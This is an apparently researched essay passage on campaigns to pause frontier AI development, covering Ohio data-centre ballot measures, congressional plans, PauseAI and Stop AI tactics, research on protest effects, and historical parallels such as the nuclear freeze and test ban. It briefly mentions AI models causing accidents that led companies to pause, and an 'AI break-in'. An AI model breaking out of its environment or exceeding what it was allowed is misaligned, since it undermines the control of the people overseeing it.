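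Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta a year earlier. Local officials in Ohio now face voters who will remember the issue, unlike PauseAI's imaginary MEP.

Ohio's ballot measures on data centres will slow construction in some places, but they haven't stopped projects already under way. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that projects with permits will largely go ahead, and more than 200 projects are planned or under construction in the state. Companies can also build elsewhere; the Cato Institute mentions Google's $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia.

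A statewide group, Conserve Ohio, wants to go further and amend the state constitution to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. It had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast for governor, so this year's record turnout will probably raise the requirement from 413,387 to more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

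Even under that ban, companies could still develop frontier AI. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a 25-megawatt building could run about 18,000 of them. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second each, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most MIRI's proposed treaty would allow for any training run, in about 39 hours. The largest new models take far more computation, and companies would find small sites inconvenient, but banning big buildings is a poor way to limit the size of training runs.

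### Whether opponents of data centres want a halt

The best evidence that people who dislike AI in general are more likely to vote against data centres comes from another exit poll. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to one.

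Dislike of AI doesn't seem to be the main reason, though. When the researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and one of them just wanted AI to be better regulated and proven safe before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

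The organisers' views differ as much as the voters' do. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she isn't against AI in general but thinks the industry has ignored local people. Austin Baurichter of Conserve Ohio wants no new data centres built anywhere in the world. He talked about drinking water and his neighbours' lives, not about extinction.

Campaigners for a halt may be able to recruit some opponents of data centres, who have already collected signatures and won elections. But the 73% who voted for bans in Ohio don't necessarily support a halt. Many would presumably be satisfied if companies built the same data centres in Malaysia.

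### What the new Congress is planning

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has promised to protect consumers from higher energy costs. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models and companies to be liable when their systems cause harm. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which hopes to reduce AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership.

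None of these plans would pause advanced AI development. The leading proposals include safety standards, audits and mandatory incident reports, and some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their own systems. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a pause, because it would let the government intervene when a particular model poses a catastrophic risk.

Any of these could still fail. To overcome a presidential veto, supporters need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto should push Democrats towards lighter rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James,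 thinks legislation is more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, and a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that Congress would slow AI development. They also worried that the industry's enormous spending wouldn't pay off, so the size of the fall doesn't show how much regulation they expected.

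In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. His argument is more modest than MIRI's and perhaps more likely to persuade legislators, but a pause on those terms could end as soon as Congress passed an AI law.

Congress was moving faster on chips. In November a scandal over Nvidia's connections to China strengthened a bipartisan push to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill, which House leaders of both parties supported. Like earlier export controls, these were meant to slow China.

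### Britain and the European Union

British voters support a pause in AI development at least as strongly as Americans do. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the bill to ban superintelligence comes from the MP Alex Sobel rather than the government.

The EU's AI Act has placed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but it doesn't limit how powerful those models can be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, after companies and some governments complained about the burden. It did so even though polls showed that Europeans want rules for AI.

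### How far pressure has got

Opponents of AI have had their clearest wins when blocking proposals. They kept a ban on state AI laws out of the 2025 budget bill and kept data centres out of dozens of communities. In both cases they were defending the status quo and had allies with concerns other than extinction.

When the public has wanted something new from AI companies, it has gotten less than it asked for. Californians got SB 53 instead of SB 1047, and Americans got a voluntary accord instead of regulation. Public concern has probably shaped what politicians propose, especially presidential hopefuls, but companies and officials have had at least as much influence on what governments adopt.

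None of this has stopped any frontier AI development. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed accidents with their own models. The local bans may eventually make computing power scarcer and more expensive, which would slow development a little.

Voters have hardly tried to force a halt to AI development, so the record doesn't prove that public pressure can't achieve one. Few voters cared about AI before 2026, and in November most of those who cared about it were voting on electricity, water and noise.

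## What the campaigns took from social movements, and what protests achieve

Millions of Americans tell pollsters they would accept a pause, but very few have done anything about it. The campaigns want to organise these people using methods taken from earlier movements and the scholars who studied them, and PauseAI has borrowed the most.

### Four roles and four displays

Bill Moyer, an American organiser who worked on Martin Luther King's Chicago campaign in 1966, argued in *Doing Democracy* (2001) that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens are respectable members of the public who make the movement's view seem normal. Rebels force the issue onto the agenda through protest and defiance. Change agents organise ordinary people and gradually win over the majority. Reformers work inside institutions to turn the demand into law. A movement tends to stall if it lacks one role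 or if one crowds out the others.

PauseAI considers itself a change agent. It counts ControlAI and MIRI as reformers, and leaves the rebel role to groups that draw on general anger at AI. It expects most people to see it as a rebel because it holds protests, but says it marches to show politicians how many supporters it has and how serious they are.

If Moyer was right, PauseAI needs rebels, yet it is wary of the groups that play that role. PauseAI concedes that the four roles are only a rule of thumb. Moyer drew them largely from campaigns he knew at first hand, which is a good basis for advice but weak evidence for a general law.

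PauseAI also relies on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) that movements impress the authorities by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Neat clothes and clergy among the marchers suggest worthiness. Matching badges show unity, signatures show numbers, and marching in bad weather shows commitment. Tilly thought a strong display of one quality could partly make up for a weak display of another.

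PauseAI applies this to letters. It expects politicians to care more about how many constituents took the trouble to find out whom to write to than about how well they write. But it has also built a tool, Activoice, that lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. This produces more emails, each showing less commitment. When ControlAI's British supporters emailed politicians in large numbers, they gained very few signatures.

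The four displays can also conflict. A protester who chains herself to a door shows commitment, but many people will think less of her. Allies with other complaints about AI add numbers but weaken unity. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* describes the London march in February 2026, where an illustrator carried a flag calling AI "the thief of everything" and another marcher feared that an AI would turn him into paperclips, a philosopher's famous example of what could happen if an AI pursued a badly chosen goal.

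### Recruiting people who recruit others

Ella Baker, who organised for the civil rights movement from the 1940s, distrusted campaigns that depended on a famous leader. She spent much of her time preparing local people to lead their own campaigns. The political scientist Hahrie Han reached a similar view in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), after comparing local branches of two American associations. The branches that kept many members active not only asked large numbers of people for small favours but also coached their volunteers and gave them real responsibility.

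PauseAI calls its version "recursive organising", because each organiser trains the next. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a city where somebody wants to start a group, helps with leaflets and the first event, and then brings the group into a monthly call. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended a training conference in Brussels in February 2026, and PauseAI says some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. But some early groups collapsed when one or two volunteers moved away or got busy.

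It also has to work very fast. PauseAI UK's target of 10,000 dedicated volunteers is about a hundred times the number it can count on now. To reach that target in three years, the number of volunteers would have to grow about 4.6-fold each year (4.6³ ≈ 100). If 30% of volunteers dropped out every year, each one would have to recruit about four others a year. If each recruited only one, the number would grow 1.7-fold a year, and reaching 10,000 would take nearly nine years.

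Those newcomers will probably be people the volunteers already know. The sociologist Doug McAdam (1986) studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 project that took mostly white students to Mississippi to register Black voters. He compared 720 applicants who went with 239 who withdrew. The two groups believed in the cause about equally strongly, but those who went had more experience of activism, belonged to more organisations and knew more of the other participants.

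Damon Centola, whose naming game produced the 25% tipping point, offers an explanation in *How Behavior Spreads* (2018). News can spread through a single acquaintance, but before people take a demanding or controversial step, they usually want to see several others they trust take it. In a 2010 experiment, he gave 1,528 people anonymous online "health buddies" and emailed them whenever a buddy joined a health forum. In networks where people's buddies were also each other's buddies, so that one person could get several emails, 54% joined the forum, compared with 38% in networks with random links.

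Joining a free forum is hardly a sacrifice, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about marching or going to jail. Along with McAdam's result, though, it is a reason to doubt that advertising can build a movement. An advertisement might convince Denise, the Ohio bookkeeper, that AI could kill her, but she still probably won't go to a protest in Columbus unless her sister and two colleagues are going.

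### Permitted marches and locked doors

PauseAI US requires volunteers to sign an agreement to stay non-violent and obey the law. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the group said that Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had wanted to do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors.

A Stop AI organiser set out the group's alternative in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024). Activists would block OpenAI's entrance, get arrested, and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm. If they won, they might be free to block AI offices and data centres as often as they liked.

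The organiser noted that climate activists had used this defence "with mixed results". Stop AI took more than this legal argument from the climate movement. Techdirt reports that Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion inspired the group. UnHerd reports that Reichstadter spent two weeks on hunger strike over climate change in 2022, three years before his hunger strike outside Anthropic. Extinction Rebellion had made mass arrest its main method. In April 2019 police arrested more than 1,000 of its supporters in London, and on 1 May the House of Commons declared a climate emergency.

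Stop AI copied the tactic of getting arrested, but without large numbers of people. On 22 February 2025, its members locked a chain across OpenAI's front doors and sat down in front of them, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports three arrests. That is too few to strain a city's police and courts, as a thousand would.

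The necessity defence also failed. In June 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, on four charges, although the computer scientist Stuart Russell had testified for her. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of the charges on free-speech grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and that about twenty people gathered to hear her speak about it. The verdict was predictable because California's necessity defence requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative, and other campaigners protest lawfully outside the same company.

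Some people sympathetic to the cause doubt that climate activism is a good model for AI activism. In the online discussion *Alistair's Shortform*, one participant argued that activists who block oil companies can point to wide expert agreement that carbon emissions are harmful, whereas experts don't agree that AI will cause extinction. A reader of Stop AI's plan made a similar complaint about its claim that the probability of extinction exceeds 99%. Another replied that Extinction Rebellion had also gone beyond the science and still done well. Expert opinion has since moved somewhat towards the protesters. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* mentions a recent letter in which more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies warned that capabilities could advance beyond anyone's ability to control them.

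Extinction Rebellion itself lost confidence in disruption, and on the last day of 2022 it announced that it would stop relying on blockades and prioritize attendance at its protests over arrests. Kaufmyn said in 2026 that Stop AI was shifting its focus from company executives to the legislators in City Hall, which brings it closer to PauseAI's approach.

### How many people have turned out

The London march in February drew about 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, the co-organiser, counted 500 over the whole day, including the citizens' assembly. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 had drawn a few dozen. On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street. Anews reported "hundreds" of marchers, while the Russian state agency TASS reported around 1,000, as cited in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

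If protests doubled in size every seven months, as PauseAI UK hopes, a march of 300 people in February would be followed by one of about 730 in November (300 × 2^(9/7)). Both accounts are compatible with that. But two marches aren't enough to establish a growth rate, and the second came after months of alarming news.

The San Francisco protests did not grow in this way. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people marched in March, by the organiser's count, and about 400 on 11 July. RF-News' *San Francisco* puts the July march at around 350 and calls it the largest protest against AI development in American history. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports only dozens of protesters on 17 September. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) reports about two dozen outside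 a technology conference that morning.

The "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October covered far more places. Irreplaceable, which launched only in August, organised rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about two dozen people in San Francisco. If every rally had been that size, the nationwide total would have been about 1,200.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Reported by |
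|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 (organiser's count) | Financial Express |
| Saturday 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | 350 to 400 | RF-News, Financial Express |
| Thursday 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Two dozen to "dozens" | Torrez, Africanews |
| Tuesday 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, with rallies in other cities | About two dozen in San Francisco | KQED |
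| Saturday 21 November 2026 | London | Hundreds to about 1,000 | Anews, Подмосковье сегодня |

Turnout in September and October was low partly because both protests fell on working days. But September was full of alarming news about AI. If such news automatically led people to protest, more than a few dozen should have come out in the city where the companies are based, even on a Thursday.

The campaigns also have little money. By its own figures, PauseAI had spent under $600,000 since 2023, less than 1% of what AI super PACs put into the midterms. It also says that about 200 people a month apply to volunteer and that its French chapter has more than a hundred paying members. Its head, Maxime Fournes, said while asking for donations that he was more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large and effective movement within two years.

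### Whether protests change votes

When a town votes for a protest's cause after the protest, the protest may have won votes, or it may have been large because many people there already agreed. Researchers can use rain to help separate the two explanations. Rain keeps some protesters at home but has little to do with a town's politics, so researchers can compare places where rain was equally likely but fell on only some of them.

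Andreas Madestam and colleagues used this method in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013). On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, attended by between 440,000 and 810,000 people. Where the weather stayed dry, rallies were larger and the movement's local groups were stronger afterwards. Republicans also won more votes there in 2010, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. The researchers' estimates suggest that the rallies brought Republicans roughly three to six million votes, several for every person who attended.

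Bouke Klein Teeselink and Georgios Melios applied the method to the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. In *Weather to Protest* (2021), they estimate that when an extra 1% of a county's population protested, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 5.6 percentage points. If the same effect held for AI protests, about 1,400 protesters could shift the vote in a congressional district of 780,000 people by one point, compared with the 400 who protested in San Francisco in July.

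It probably doesn't hold for AI. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons, 2024) examines fourteen American protest movements from 2017 to 2022. It compares opinion before and after each movement began, and between places with more and fewer protests. Most movements prompted plenty of internet searches and tweets, but only the George Floyd protests measurably changed political attitudes or votes. The other thirteen included campaigns with far more supporters than the campaign against AI has.

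Using rain to estimate the effect of protests has problems too. One weather system covers many neighbouring counties, so a study of thousands of counties has far fewer independent cases than it seems to. Jonathan Mellon (2024) collected 194 variables that researchers had linked to the weather, any of which might affect an election independently of protests.

If the Tea Party result is right, it supports PauseAI's emphasis on organisation, because places with good weather on the day of the protests later had stronger local groups. But Tea Party supporters also had a political party to vote for. PauseAI stays out of party politics, so its protests have no obvious candidate to help.

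### What violence and disruption do to a cause

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near non-violent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to estimate that the riots after Martin Luther King's murder moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Even a small shift mattered that November, when Richard Nixon won a close election.

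In a smaller study from Spain, Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) were already running a survey when riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016. Support for the 15-M movement, which campaigned against austerity and corruption, was 12 points lower among people interviewed after the riots than before. The movement seems to have lost support among people with weaker ties to it, while its core supporters stayed loyal. A campaign to halt AI development has very few core supporters and many lukewarm ones.

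Violence doesn't always lose votes. Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) reported that both Black and white residents became more willing to vote for spending on public schools after the Los Angeles riots of 1992. But these residents lived close to the events and already had a sympathetic cause on the ballot.

Nonviolent disruption can hurt the groups that use it but help more moderate groups in the same movement. Researchers call the influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) told 2,772 people about invented animal rights and climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, apparently because the moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison. Support did not increase when the other group only had a more radical agenda.

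Social Change Lab, where Cathy Rogers works, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. It surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no control group, so other news that week could explain some of the rise.

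Rogers gave Transformer a less certain example, Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand home insulation. The public disliked the blockades, and the group itself said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to insulation so that moderate groups could win policy changes. Household energy prices also rose by more than half in April 2022, which must have made insulation much more popular.

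Stop AI might therefore help PauseAI, which makes a fairly similar demand by milder means. But Stop AI would first need to be much better known, because a group that gathers twenty people outside City Hall can't do much to make another group look moderate by comparison. About nine in ten people in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil.

If the flank effect means that radicals mainly help moderates, a successful protest movement against AI might do more for people who want audits and safety standards than for those who want a halt. PauseAI US would count that as a partial success, but anyone who believes that standards can't prevent extinction would not.

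### Waiting for the whirlwind

PauseAI has stayed small in the three and a half years since it began in May 2023, and sceptics may reasonably expect it to remain small. PauseAI answers that movements grow in sudden bursts. It takes the idea from *This Is an Uprising* (2016), in which the activist writers Mark and Paul Engler describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when a dramatic event brings in far more people than organisers could have recruited. The phrase goes back to the Chicago organiser Nicholas von Hoffman. After an unexpectedly huge crowd came to hear the Freedom Riders, who had challenged segregation on interstate buses, in 1961, he decided that his group should drop its usual methods and try to guide a movement that had already begun.

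The history of gay rights in America fits this pattern well. Activists picketed Independence Hall in Philadelphia every 4 July from 1965 to 1969, with about forty people the first time and perhaps 150 the last. A week before the last picket, a police raid on the Stonewall Inn in New York set off riots. The organisers, who already had a mailing list and an annual event, replaced the picket with a march in New York on the anniversary of the riots, and thousands came. Pickets that never grew are mostly forgotten, so examples like this one can make the pattern look more common than it is.

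Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, prefers the example of British abolitionists, who began as a small committee in 1787 and opposed an industry that much of the economy depended on. They won over the public quickly, but Parliament took twenty years to ban the slave trade, which is longer than Miller and his colleagues expect to have.

A standing organisation is useful in a whirlwind, but if no whirlwind comes, much of the preparation will be wasted. PauseAI replies that nobody can build an organisation after the event, because attention fades too soon. By mid-2026 it had used its rapid-response system for such events once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Volunteers said the system's broadcast helped them explain the news to others.

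That summer and autumn were a fair test of this theory, and the results were mixed. Campaigners had an AI break-in, a resignation and a worried industry to talk about, which is more than most movements get. PauseAI was badly placed to use these events, having warned in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October. Irreplaceable moved fastest, going from its launch to rallies in 50 places in about two months. It could do this because its partners already had mailing lists and experienced organisers. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including the nurses' union National Nurses United and the Women's March. So PauseAI is probably right that a movement needs an organisation in place before an opportunity arises, but it may not need one that was founded to work on AI.

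Even a large crowd might have achieved little in the autumn of 2026. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a window of opportunity opens when attention to a problem, a ready-made solution and a favourable political mood coincide. Campaigners had attention and a proposed solution in the Sanders–Casar bill, but the mood in the White House and the Republican Congress was unfavourable, and rallies of two dozen people were unlikely to improve it.

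### Drift, capture and party politics

A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. The chapter keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction, but this gets harder as a group grows from dozens of members to thousands.

Someone else could also take over what the campaigners build. One participant in an online discussion of PauseAI's plans raised the case of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railways. Some historians believe the railways ended up using it to limit competition among themselves. Large AI companies could similarly use the public anger raised by the campaigners to set up a respectable-looking safety consortium, persuade governments to let it decide which research is allowed, and then ban everybody's research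 except their own.

Others in the discussion thought that even this might slow the race, since fewer developers would be in it. That depends on how hard the remaining developers push, and they would be richer and harder to regulate than before. PauseAI takes the danger seriously. Its central organisation can take the name away from a chapter that strays, and chapters pass important press requests to it. When an Australian volunteer suggested ethical investment guidelines for AI companies, a colleague from climate activism recognised within minutes how companies could abuse them, because he or she had seen oil companies do something similar.

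These rules apply only to people who want to use PauseAI's name. Irreplaceable's partners include the Sunrise Movement, Blue Future and Schools Drop ICE, but no well-known conservative organisation. If the public comes to associate a halt with these groups, Republicans may conclude that it isn't for them, however carefully PauseAI chooses its words. The partners are also the main reason the October walkout reached 50 places, so campaigners may have to choose between growing quickly and staying outside party politics.

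### The risk of violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a leader of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman.

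That month, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that he had written essays about AI causing human extinction. By July he was awaiting a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either group. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years and received a warning for one of them. On Stop AI's forum, he had asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after the group said yes.

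Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that people who keep announcing the end of the world shouldn't be surprised when an anxious young listener takes drastic action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame such attacks on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can make them resentful. PauseAI similarly argues that people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

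Both sides are probably partly right. A message that everyone may soon die will reach some unstable people if it reaches enough of the public, and a campaign can't vet its audience the way it vets its volunteers. But AI executives and prominent scientists have spread the same warning to far larger audiences than PauseAI has. Closing the protest groups wouldn't stop the warning from spreading, but it would remove the moderators who told this man he couldn't discuss violence.

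The attack doesn't seem to have destroyed support for a pause, which about half of Americans still preferred in September. But no pollster asked the same question shortly before and after the attack, so a smaller loss could have gone unnoticed. Nobody died, and most people had never heard of PauseAI. If the campaigns become as well known as they hope, another attack could lose them much more support.

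## What earlier campaigns against technologies show

No public campaign has halted AI development, but campaigns against other technologies have sometimes succeeded. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, doubts that these successes mean much for AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he argues that societies have never permanently kept out a general-purpose technology, such as printing or electricity. The Ottoman Empire held off printing in Turkish until the 1720s, and Japan shut out most foreign technology for over two centuries before accepting it.

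Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that even a short delay could matter a great deal for AI. By that standard, a delay of two centuries would be a major success. He also thinks electricity is the wrong comparison, because a few tinkerers developed it, whereas a handful of very rich companies are developing frontier AI while their governments compete. He looked instead for technologies with similarly powerful backers and similarly worried opponents, and found several that governments had restrained.

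### Estimating what protesters contributed

It is hard to tell how much protesters influenced any of these outcomes. The sociologist Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, points out that officials rarely credit protesters and prefer to present policy changes as their own achievement. Activists' accounts are unreliable too, because they usually asked for much more than they got and may not recognise a partial victory.

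For each case, Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of the outcome. If a ban would have had a 20% chance without protests and a 60% chance with them, the protests contributed 40 points. He had originally subtracted the chance without protests from 100%, which would have given 80 points in this example. He changed the definition after a reader pointed out that this treats the actual outcome as if it had been certain.

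These estimates are Harrison's own judgements and are not based on a formula or dataset. He spent only two to four hours on most cases, although he had already spent 70 to 80 hours studying genetically modified crops and had surveyed six historians about them. He discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. His ranges are still useful for comparing cases, because they show where he thinks protest mattered a lot or a little.

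### The nuclear freeze

The campaign most like the one for an AI pause began in 1979, when Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her proposal, the nuclear freeze, was that both countries should stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* notes that all versions of the proposal called for a freeze that each side could verify.

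Forsberg was right about the public. The historian Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982 and that 2.3 million signed petitions. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. The Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, says that more than 18 million people voted on it and 60% were in favour. About 11 million people therefore voted for the freeze, nearly 5% of the American population. In five polls taken in 1983, support averaged 72% and opposition 20%.

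The main opponent was the Reagan administration, which was building new nuclear weapons and saw the freeze as a threat to its plans. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and told them to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

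The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. But according to *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024), amendments had lengthened it from 16 lines to 152. It now only urged the president to decide "when and how" to have a freeze, instead of calling for an immediate one. Congressman Leon Panetta told his colleagues that both hawks and doves could read whatever they liked into it. The Senate still rejected the resolution.

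In 1982 the Federation of American Scientists hoped that supporters of a nuclear freeze would punish hostile legislators at the polls, as opponents of abortion did. Two years later the Democrats put the freeze in their platform and lost 49 of 50 states to Reagan. Many people who supported the freeze must have voted for him anyway. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

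This is an awkward result for anyone who thinks that a large enough majority will get its way. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, compared more than 500 polls with American decisions on four earlier nuclear issues and proposed a scale:

| Public support | Effect on policy, according to Graham |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decision-makers |
| 50–59% | A popular president can defy it, at some political risk |
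| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful officials |
| 70–79% | Makes the political system act and deters opponents |
| 80% or more | Sweeps all opposition away |

On Graham's scale, the freeze should have won with 72% support, but it did not. His four cases end in 1980, so the freeze is a fair test of the scale. In his defence, he thought the level of support was only one of three factors, along with how well political activists understood public opinion and how skilfully they communicated.

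Some of the 72% support was also weaker than it looked. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argued that Americans liked the idea of a freeze but had consistently opposed any agreement that would leave their country inferior or rely on the Soviets to police themselves. Heritage opposed the freeze, but its argument resembles what pollsters have found about AI. Caution loses much of its lead when they mention that strict rules might put China ahead.

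Graham's scale is even harder to apply to AI because support varies so much with the question asked. On that scale, the 48% support for a pause in Politico's poll would rarely influence anyone, while the 68% that Data for Progress found should influence policy even when powerful officials are opposed.

### The treaties that came later

Wittner still considers the freeze campaign a success because the United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts in their arsenals within a decade. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

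Protesters in Western Europe may have had an even more direct influence. In The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, Steven Miller says that antinuclear feeling there forced the Reagan administration to begin talks on European missiles early, in November 1981. That month Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which neither side would have medium-range missiles on land in Europe. The same evening, according to the History News Network, an American official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. The administration had adopted it to weaken the protests. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy the missiles.

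American activists also won some smaller fights in Congress. Cortright, who took part in the campaign, says they helped cut a planned force of 200 MX missiles to 50. Here they had allies with other motives, including ranchers and the Mormon Church, who didn't want the missiles moving around the deserts of Utah and Nevada.

Others say the arms race ended because the Soviets ruined themselves trying to keep up. A former freeze activist, writing for ZNetwork, recalls hearing George Bush make this argument and say that the Cold War would still be going on if the government had listened to the "nuclear freezers". Wittner replies that Gorbachev often met Western peace campaigners and said he had absorbed their demands into his thinking. Both explanations depend on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 for reasons that had little to do with American voters.

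Harrison estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of direction by 20 to 40 percentage points, but the chance of the treaties by only 5 to 15. The difference seems reasonable, because the public made Reagan more willing to negotiate but the treaties also required a willing Soviet leader, which the public couldn't bring about.

### The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests

The campaign against nuclear weapons won a treaty, though not the one most campaigners wanted. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. More than 30 million people in Japan, about a third of the population, signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In the United States, scientists found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's baby teeth, and mothers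 who had never thought about nuclear strategy began to worry about contaminated milk. On 1 November 1961 perhaps 50,000 women in some sixty American cities joined a one-day strike for peace.

The campaigners wanted governments to stop all nuclear tests, and many hoped nuclear disarmament would follow. Weapons scientists and many military leaders opposed them, arguing that the Soviets would cheat and that the United States needed tests to stay ahead.

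The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated, though no treaty required it. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed within weeks, and that October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

The negotiations had stalled over inspections. Other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away but could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. By early 1963 the Soviets would accept three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. The three governments gave up on banning underground tests and banned all others. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August, and the US Senate approved it 80 to 19.

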